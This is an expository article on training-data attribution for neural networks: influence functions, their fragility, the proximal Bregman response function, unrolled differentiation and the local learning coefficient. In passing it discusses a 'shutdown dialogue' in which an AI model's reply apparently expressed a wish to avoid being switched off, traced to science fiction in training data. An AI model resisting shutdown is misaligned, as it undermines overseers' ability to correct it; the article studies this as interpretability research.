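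Many training sequences influenced each typical reply. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But for the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no single sequence would have multiplied the completion's probability by more than about 2.7, a small change for a reply of many tokens. By contrast, for all six queries that used famous passages, including the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top results contained the exact text. The method can therefore detect verbatim memorization, and it found no clear case in the assistant's ordinary replies.

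As with the shutdown dialogue, larger models' influential sequences were more abstractly related to other queries. One query was a school arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. An influential sequence for the smallest model came from a legal dispute over the clips on an elevator cable, while one of the top sequences for the largest contained worked calculations of average numbers of friends. In another query, the prompt requested a false account of Canada's prime minister and the reply was a parody starring Justin Bieber. The smallest model's top 50 sequences all shared keywords with the reply, such as the band name Nickelback, whereas the largest model's included political satire and fake news articles.

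These examples are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues chose which ones to show. They sometimes showed the second- or third-ranked result instead of the first, and they usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens. They could not tell whether those sequences were errors or real effects.

Their translation test depended less on such choices. They took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. In his 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse says that in the largest model they influenced the translated shutdown dialogue as strongly as they influenced the English original.

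Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training sequences mentioned the office before the name. The researchers tested this with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence to that of the name alone. So the reversed sentence raised the probability of the name without teaching the model anything about the office.

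A later training experiment gave the same result. In his talk, Grosse describes how another group fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order, then tested it on them in the reverse order. The probability of the right answer was no better than chance, a failure now known as the reversal curse. This strongly supports influence functions, because Grosse and colleagues had already published the pattern from influence scores alone.

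EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so each score can also be split between layers. Averaged over 25,000 influential sequences for 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the largest model. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorized quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. The text with the highest scores from the middle layers alone also tended to be the most abstractly related to the query. Much of the earlier work calculated influence for only the last layer, which would miss most of these patterns.

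Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported less favourable results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, finding that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and to uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. More fundamentally, they argue that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. Measuring influence on the loss for a query partly answers this objection, but a lower loss on one fixed reply doesn't guarantee that the model will produce that reply.

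### Which text teaches reasoning, grammar and facts

Later studies used influence functions to investigate where particular abilities come from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) compared factual questions with three simple kinds of mathematical problem, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They measured the influence of documents containing 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data. Different factual questions depended on mostly different documents, but on the mathematical tasks, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on other questions of the same kind.

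"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" concludes that the models learn procedures from pretraining documents instead of looking up stored answers. The content of the most influential documents supports this conclusion, since many of them show how to reach a solution with a formula or code. The similarity of influence scores between questions of the same kind is weaker evidence, because those questions also share a format, which could by itself make their scores similar.

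In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn a grammatical construction from sentences that don't contain it. They trained five copies of a 67-million-parameter model on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and examined 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they used pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the ungrammatical version ending in "herself". They used EK-FAC to score every training sentence by how much it supported the model's preference for the grammatical version.

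They then set aside the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used for the scoring fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five copies, and the extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs did less damage, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect.

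The influence was also specific. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on the others by 0.3. The selected sentences were a median of 4.7 times as likely as the random ones to partly match the structure of the construction. This is good evidence that influence scores can pick out a group of sentences that matters for a particular ability. However, some of the largest falls were on phenomena that the original models had barely learned, so in those cases the removal did not destroy a working ability. On one of these phenomena, the original models chose the grammatical sentence only 31% of the time.

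Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the top-ranked examples contain the property that the model learned. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a given property. One property was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. The largest model trained on the full data chose the correct sentence 86% of the time, and the one trained without those sentences did so 54% of the time, close to chance. For each property, they kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

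The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best method reached 86%. For words like "anymore" it reached at most 51%, and for reflexives such as "himself" 30%. BM25 did far better on reflexives, finding a relevant sentence every time. Many of the remaining influential sentences were related to the query. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For reflexives, sentences that contained the property had more influence on models with less training data, which fits the earlier finding that influence becomes more abstract with scale.

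Facts were harder to trace. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some results were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on having rescaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text too much weight. They also report that Ruis and colleagues found a document supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

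The scores may still be right despite these low figures. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported each fact, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model evidently got many of its correct answers from other text, such as sentences that make one city a likely answer to any question about capitals.

They also compared three ways of handling curvature, all applied to compressed gradients. K-FAC did best on grammar. TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from average products of the compressed gradients, did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Ignoring curvature consistently did worst. The eigenvalue correction that distinguishes EK-FAC from K-FAC didn't clearly improve the results, so they left it out. Among the recent comparisons they cite, Quirke and colleagues (2026) found that EK-FAC and K-FAC approximated the effect of leaving an example out of fine-tuning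 better than TrackStar did. But Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that EK-FAC often did no better than ignoring curvature. Better curvature estimates seem to help, but how much depends on the task.

### What the network was shown, and what it computes

A list of influential examples is evidence that training on similar text makes a certain output more likely. Inferring how the network produces that output requires more evidence, because a network can learn different computations from the same text.

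For the shutdown dialogue, the most influential training sequences for the largest model were mostly science fiction about AI systems that behave like living things. Grosse and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant's reply imitates such stories. They found no sequences about complex planning, which they count as weak evidence that the model had not worked out that staying switched on would serve its goals. But they point out that a model could have learned to plan from many examples, each with too little influence to reach the top of the list.

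The same gap exists for reasoning. Documents that demonstrate a formula could teach a network to apply the formula, or only to produce text that resembles a worked solution. These would lead to different answers on problems unlike those in training, so testing the model on such problems would distinguish them better than a longer list of documents.

Changing the training text in controlled ways reveals more about the model's computation. The test with the invented president showed which part of a sentence had an effect, and that the model did not transfer the fact to the reverse order. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because the lower layers represent the words a model has already read, while the upper layers predict the next word. If so, training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would change how the lower layers represent the name, but not how the upper layers predict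 it. Testing this explanation would require examining or intervening on the layers themselves.

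## What a neural network's influence score estimates

The influence formula assumes an exact minimum and an invertible Hessian. Using it to predict the effect of deleting a training example also assumes that retraining would end at the same minimum. Deep networks usually break all of these assumptions, yet influence scores have predicted the results of some real training runs. The scores must therefore estimate something, though perhaps not the effect of leaving an example out.

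### How the assumptions fail

Developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling, so the checkpoint is not a minimum. Suppose the toy model $ua + v^2b$ is trained on data in which $y$ is a quarter of $b$ plus noise, and training stops at $u = 0$ and $v = 0.1$. Raising the weight of one example ($a = 0$, $b = 1$, $y = 1$) by 0.01 and then training until the loss stops falling moves $v$ by 0.407, to 0.507. Without the extra weight, $v$ would have gone to 0.5, so the example accounts for only 0.007 of the change, and the rest comes from training for longer.

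The Hessian of a large network is also degenerate. Grosse and colleagues point out that the parameters then have no unique response to a change in the data, because many settings minimize the reweighted loss equally well. Damping selects one response by favouring small changes to the parameters, but this preference comes from the researcher, not the data.

A loss with many minima poses a separate problem. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the influence formula still works at any isolated minimum with an invertible Hessian, where it predicts how that minimum moves. However, retraining may end at a different minimum. Suppose a model has two weights, $p$ and $q$, and two training examples with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(q-1)^2$. Training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$. If we remove the second example and retrain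 from $(0,0)$, we end at $(1,0)$. If we instead continue from the trained weights, they don't change, because the remaining gradient is zero. The influence formula also gives zero, although the second example is the only reason that $q$ has its value. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit all of its data in this way.

Finally, the derivation assumes that the trained weights depend only on the data, but they also depend on the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds give different networks, and the difference between them can easily exceed the effect of removing one example among thousands.

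### The fragility results

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much these failures matter for image classifiers. For each network they chose two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a middling loss, and took the 40 training images with the most influence on each. They removed these one at a time and continued training from the trained weights, for 6% of the original number of steps. Then they compared the resulting changes in loss with the influence scores.

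The table gives the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. The table lists the architectures roughly from shallowest to deepest. All these networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
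|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small CNN has 2,600 parameters, and Koh and Liang originally used it to show that influence functions work. Each figure is based on one test image and 40 deletions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the decline with depth is clear.

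Weight decay and network width also affected the correlation. On Iris, a tiny data set of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Errors in approximating the inverse Hessian cannot explain the decline, because the exact inverse was available in these tests. But weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet18's highest-loss image was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

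On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The retraining itself was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested removing groups of examples for a more reliable comparison.

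These results made influence functions look unsuitable for deep learning but did not establish the cause. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the cause unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, where they examined both the scores and the procedures used to validate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice.

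### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) wrote the most influential reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They started with retraining from scratch and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched what influence functions compute. At each step, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved. The table shows the average distances for an image classifier on MNIST and for a two-layer transformer language model.

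| Change to the procedure | Name | ResNet-20 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained weights, not from scratch | Warm-start gap | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Penalize distance from the trained weights | Proximity gap | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Preserve the current predictions instead of fitting the labels | Non-convergence gap | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Replace the response with its linear approximation | Linearization error | 0.001 | 5.0 |
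| Invert the matrix approximately, with LiSSA | Solver error | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, which has one minimum, the discrepancy from each of the five steps was zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, the first three steps produced most of the discrepancy. Bae and colleagues call these three discrepancies gaps rather than errors because each one changes the question being answered. The last two are errors in the calculation, and they are very small in the ResNet but larger in the transformer, where the linearization error is about a sixth of the proximity gap.

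The procedure after the third step defines the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f_i(w), f_i(w^*)\big) + \varepsilon\,\ell_z(w) + \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2,$$

where $f_i(w)$ is the network's output on training example $i$.

The first term penalizes changes in the network's predictions. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new output and a straight-line extrapolation from the old one:

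$$D_i(y, y^*) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^*) - \nabla\ell_i(y^*)^\top(y - y^*).$$

For half the squared error, this term equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-y^*)^2$. For a language model's loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In both cases the true labels cancel, so the term preserves the network's current predictions whether or not they are correct.

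The second term changes the weight of example $z$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the value for deleting $z$, pushes the network to do worse on $z$, and a positive $\varepsilon$ pushes it to do better. The third term penalizes changes to the network's weights, with strength equal to the damping $\delta$.

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the minimum is at $w^*$, however early training stopped. The second derivative of the first term at that point is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, because the gradient of $D_i$ with respect to the outputs is zero there. Repeating the classical derivation with this objective gives

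$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -(G + \delta I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(w^*),$$

which is the formula that researchers already used. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats the damped Gauss–Newton score as exact for this objective, while *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) describes it as a first-order approximation. Both are right. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the result of a finite change in weight is an approximation.

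In the toy model stopped at $v = 0.1$, an extra weight of 0.01 on the example moves the PBRF's $v$ by 0.041 without damping, and the linear formula predicts 0.050. The effect was 0.007 when the model was trained to the end. The PBRF moves further because changing $v$ near 0.1 has little effect on the predictions, so the first term barely penalizes the change.

The PBRF matched influence scores far better than retraining did. Bae and colleagues tested five kinds of network trained on MNIST, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. The influence scores had a Spearman correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. Random examples are a harder test than the highly ranked ones in Basu and colleagues' table. In a small network on MNIST, Basu and colleagues had found much lower correlations for examples with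 modest scores.

A simpler experiment by Bae and colleagues supports the unfinished-training explanation. They continued training twice from the same weights, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference between the results, which cancels most of the effect of longer training. For a small network on MNIST, the correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.53.

The two groups disagree about how much the starting point of retraining matters. Basu and colleagues found similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the trained weights, whereas Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start gap, the difference in results between those two starting points, was among the largest gaps they measured.

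Another objection to the PBRF is that it was built to match the formula. A high correlation between the two shows that the linear approximation and the solver work, but not that the answer is useful. To test usefulness, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a subset of MNIST. Both the PBRF and influence scores helped to find the wrong labels. This is good evidence for using them to choose examples for inspection, but weaker evidence for claims about what a network would have learned without those examples. Pushing a trained network to do worse on an example can have quite different effects from never training it on that example, as the model with weights $p$ and $q$ illustrates.

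### Scoring predictions against retraining

Many users want to know what would happen with different training data. Deleting a single example gives a weak signal, so researchers usually test predictions on groups of examples, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the training data, retrain on each subset, and measure the loss on a query. They make a prediction for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured losses, averaged over many queries. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each, averaging over the seeds.

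The regression through $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$ is small enough to work through. For the query $(4,4)$, the influence scores of the three points are −1.42, −5.67 and +7.09. There are three subsets of two points:

| Points kept | Sum of scores | Loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ | −7.09 | 0 |
| $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$ | +1.42 | 3.83 |
| $(1,1)$ and $(3,6)$ | +5.67 | 6.48 |

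The two columns have the same order, so the LDS for this query is 1. If the last two losses were swapped, it would be 0.5. The formula's predictions for the three losses are 0.94, 3.78 and 5.20, so the LDS can be perfect even when the predictions have substantial errors. Multiplying every influence score by a thousand would leave the LDS unchanged.

A high LDS means that the scores, added together, correctly order the outcomes of retraining on random subsets of a given size. The result may not carry over to other sizes. In Bae and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the linearization error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that the top ten examples on a list are the most influential ones. The scores could reflect the effect of broad groups, such as all the images of one class, but order the examples within each group badly. A more direct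 test of the list is to remove its top examples, retrain, and check whether the network's answer changes.

A low LDS is hard to interpret if the researchers retrained the model only a few times on each subset, because differences between seeds can hide a real effect.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling avoids the assumption that training has finished. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final weights with respect to the weight of an example. Let $r_k$ be the derivative of the parameters after $k$ steps. If every step uses all the data and has size $\eta$, then

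$$r_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\,r_k - \eta\,\nabla\ell_z(w_k).$$

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which fades quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. The second term adds the example's effect at the current step. With small batches, this term contributes only at steps whose batch contains the example. The gradient of the observable converts the final $r_k$ into a score, as in the classical formula.

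If $r_k$ converges, its limit $r$ satisfies $Hr = -\nabla\ell_z$. The classical formula is therefore the limit of unrolling when training converges to a minimum with an invertible Hessian. Before convergence, the classical formula and unrolling can give very different results. Suppose gradient descent with very small steps took the toy model from $v = 0.05$ to $v = 0.1$. Repeating the run for the same length of time, with an extra weight of 0.01 on the example throughout, moves the endpoint by 0.0028. The PBRF gave 0.041, about fifteen times as much.

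Exact unrolling is expensive because the usual way of computing it stores the parameters from every step. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues, the largest network anyone had applied it to before 2024 had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature $h$, a segment of $K$ steps then multiplies the example's gradient by

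$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K h}}{h}.$$

In steep directions this is close to $1/h$, as in the classical formula. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, because the length of training limits how far the parameters can move. Dividing by $h + \delta$ has nearly the same effect if $\delta = 1/(\eta K)$, so damping can approximate the effect of limited training time, which gives researchers a principled way to choose $\delta$. In the toy run, $\eta K$ is 1.42, so $\delta$ is about 0.7. The damped Gauss–Newton formula then predicts a movement of 0.0027, close to the true 0.0028.

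SOURCE can also handle training in stages. To estimate the effect of an example from the first stage, it calculates the response at the end of that stage and multiplies it by $e^{-\eta K h}$ for each later stage. Classical influence functions cannot represent the order of the stages. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested it on models of up to 120 million parameters, including GPT-2. They report that it predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, particularly when training had not converged or had several stages.

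Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative through training exactly, using an algorithm that replays the run. They also change the target. If $\hat f$ is a prediction and $f$ is the outcome of retraining with a random seed, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

No choice of $\hat f$ can reduce the variance. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so they estimate how this particular run would have ended with different data. They tested this on an image classifier (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10) by removing random sets of 1% of the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25.

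This approach requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples causes only a small change in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though slight adjustments can often make them so. An exact derivative can still mispredict the effect of removing an example. In the model with weights $p$ and $q$, unrolling a long run also gives a response close to zero for the second example, even though removing it changes $q$ from 1 to 0.

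### The distribution of trained networks

Fixing the seed is one way to deal with randomness in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead include the randomness in what they estimate. They treat training as drawing a network from a probability distribution that depends on the data, and ask how that distribution changes when an example is missing.

An example can affect this distribution without changing its average. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a test input the most, but removing its neighbour made predictions vary much more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained small networks without random subsets of the data, and ranked the subsets by their effect on the mean and on the variance. On MNIST, only 11% of the subsets in the top tenth by one measure were also in the top tenth by the other. The LDS compares average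 outcomes, so it does not measure effects on the variance.

This view offers a different explanation of the fragility results. If single runs vary a lot, a method could correctly predict the average effect of a deletion and still fail to predict the result of any one retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a small regression network by comparing the effects of different deletions with estimates from unrolling. The correlation was close to zero with single runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds for each deletion.

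Bae and colleagues concluded in 2022 that influence functions estimate a different quantity from the one leave-one-out retraining measures, but these results suggest that part of the mismatch was noise. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the 2022 comparison with many seeds per deletion, which is feasible for small networks but not for large language models.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a result about what influence functions sample. Take a network drawn from the distribution for the full data and shift its parameters by

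$$\frac{1}{n}H^{+}\nabla\ell_z(w^*).$$

Here $H^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts it in curved directions and ignores flat ones. The shifted network is approximately a draw from the distribution of networks trained without $z$. If we apply the shift to many trained networks, the shifted collection should therefore resemble a collection trained without $z$, but an influence score doesn't have to predict where one particular retraining would end.

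The proof shows that the response from unrolling converges to the influence formula plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The minimum need not be unique, but the step size must shrink towards zero in a suitable way, the run must end at a local minimum, not a saddle point, and the example must not push the parameters along flat directions. Training must also approach the minimum quickly enough. The original toy model, where the loss rises as $v^4$, fails this last condition because the distance to the minimum shrinks only as one over the square root of time. The theorem therefore covers directions in which the loss is exactly flat, but not all degenerate minima.

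A second theorem gives a similar result without following the training run. It assumes that trained networks follow a Boltzmann distribution, which has the same form as the local posterior without the Gaussian term. As the temperature goes to zero, the influence formula gives the best small shift from the distribution for the full data to the one for the reweighted data. The theorem also requires the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum.

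In an experiment on a small regression network, the correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached 90% late in training, and the missing flat component hardly affected the predictions. However, of the methods tested, only unrolling captured changes in variance well. There is therefore limited evidence that influence functions describe the whole distribution rather than just its average.

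### Tests on language models

The strongest result for a language model comes from Ilyas and Engstrom. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, on instructions and responses, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time. The exact derivative predicted the losses on test examples with a correlation of 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.

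This helps explain earlier failures, such as the poor results Li and colleagues reported. The Gemma result suggests that a linear prediction is accurate enough for changes of this size if it uses the derivative of the actual training run. The older methods fail because they use a different derivative.

But the test covers only fine-tuning, not the much longer initial training. It also scores predictions against one run with a fixed seed, a harsh standard for methods meant to predict average behaviour.

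Influence scores can still find text that matters, as Dai and colleagues showed by removing about the top-ranked 2.5% of their sentences. These sentences probably have a much larger combined effect than a random 1% of the data, so a rough estimate can identify them even if it cannot distinguish random subsets from one another.

Exact derivatives cannot yet replace influence functions in the kind of search that Grosse and colleagues carried out, because one calculation covers every possible subset of the training data but only a single query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method meant to recover the derivatives for many queries at once.

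### Choosing the quantity

Which quantity a score should estimate depends on what the user wants to know. The lists of influential passages for large language models belong in the second row of this table because they come from damped Gauss–Newton scores at a single checkpoint.

| Question | Quantity that answers it |
|---|---|
| How does an isolated minimum move if this example counts slightly more? | Classical influence function |
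| If I push this network to do better or worse on the example while preserving its other predictions and weights, what else changes? | PBRF, which the damped Gauss–Newton score approximates |
| How would this run have ended without these examples, with the same seed and data order? | Retraining with the same seed, or a prediction from the exact derivative through the run |
| How would networks trained without these examples behave on average? | Average over retrainings, or an estimate from unrolling or SOURCE |
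| What if the example had been missing from an early stage of training? | Retraining from that stage, or SOURCE with a segment for each stage |
| Would removing the example make training runs more or less alike? | Change in variance across seeds |
| Which examples should I check for wrong labels? | PBRF or influence score, followed by inspection |

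## Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Unlike the Hessian or damping, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can distinguish directions where the loss rises slowly from those where it never rises. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to extend Bayesian statistics to degenerate models.

### Where flat directions come from

Some flat directions follow from a network's architecture. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights and bias that feed the unit and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Similarly, two of an attention head's weight matrices affect its output only through their product, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

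Other flat directions depend on the data. If a unit outputs zero on every example, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units always give the same output, raising the outgoing weight of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount does not change the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues extend this to any layer in which some units' outputs are fixed combinations of the others'. They also find flat directions when the gradients that reach a layer depend on each other in the same way, and when ReLU units switch on for exactly the same examples. They do not expect this list to be complete.

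Rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes, so curvature is a poor measure of how tightly data constrain the network. Suppose a single unit predicts $s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(rx)$ from positive inputs with a mean square of one, and the best fit has $rs = 1$. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the highest curvature is 2 at $r = s = 1$. At $r = 0.1$ and $s = 10$, which give the same function, it is about 100.

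Flat directions also make it impossible to calculate the volume of the low-loss region around $w^*$ from second derivatives alone. At a minimum with an invertible Hessian $H$ and $d$ parameters, the volume of the region with excess loss below a small $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$. A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero, so the formula gives an infinite volume even though the true volume near $w^*$ is finite.

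### Defining the coefficient by volume

Take a small ball around $w^*$ in which no point has a lower loss than $w^*$ itself. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. Lau and colleagues define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ in

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \varepsilon \to 0.$$

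Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When $m = 1$, the logarithm disappears, and each halving of the permitted excess loss divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. Specifying the smaller region then takes $\lambda$ more bits, or 100 more bits for a network with an LLC of 100.

Four small losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves:

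- For $w^2$, the permitted values run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Their total length is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$.
- For $w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{4}$. The permitted range shrinks more slowly because the loss rises more slowly.
- For $(u+v)^2$, the permitted region is a strip along the line $u = -v$. Its width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and its length stays fixed, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ although there are two parameters.
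- For $u^2v^2$, the region is a cross along both axes, with arms that narrow away from the centre. In the square where $u$ and $v$ lie between −1 and 1, its area is $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)$. This gives $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $m = 2$.

In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the LLC is $d/2$. The table compares the true coefficient with $d/2$ and with half the rank of the Hessian (the rank is the number of directions with non-zero curvature).

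| Excess loss | $d/2$ | Half the Hessian's rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The local learning coefficient equals half the rank of the Hessian when the loss is locally a sum of squares. Otherwise, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, half the rank is only a lower bound. The coefficient is at most $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

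When a loss is a sum of terms that share no parameters, their LLCs add. The original toy model has excess loss $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^4$, so its LLC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$. When $y$ instead depends on $b$, the loss becomes quadratic in both directions at the new minimum and the LLC rises to 1. The LLC therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

Rescaling the ReLU unit doesn't change its LLC. Lau and colleagues prove this for any smooth, invertible change of parameters. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change $c$ but not the exponent.

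### How a Bayesian learner trades loss against the coefficient

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each region of parameter space. For a small region $B$ around $w^*$ and a prior $\varphi$, this probability is proportional to

$$Z_n = \int_{B} e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so the most probable region has the lowest free energy. Parameters whose excess loss is much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing to the integral. It is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ when $m = 1$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the leading terms of Watanabe's expansion:

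$$F_n = nL(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{terms that stay bounded}.$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 100, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 200. If we keep only the first two terms of the free energy, the learner favors the first solution as long as $100\log n$ exceeds $0.01n$, which holds until about 117,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the second solution's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 relative to the first, but its larger coefficient raises it by 921. With 200,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 2,000 and the larger coefficient raises it by 1,221, so the learner favors the second. A difference of 100 in the omitted bounded terms would move the crossover by about 11,000 examples.

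When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is favoured, and more strongly as the amount of data grows. If the coefficients are 10 and 12 and there are 1,000 examples, the leading terms favour the first solution by a factor of $1000^2$, or one million. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference internal model selection because it operates between solutions within one model.

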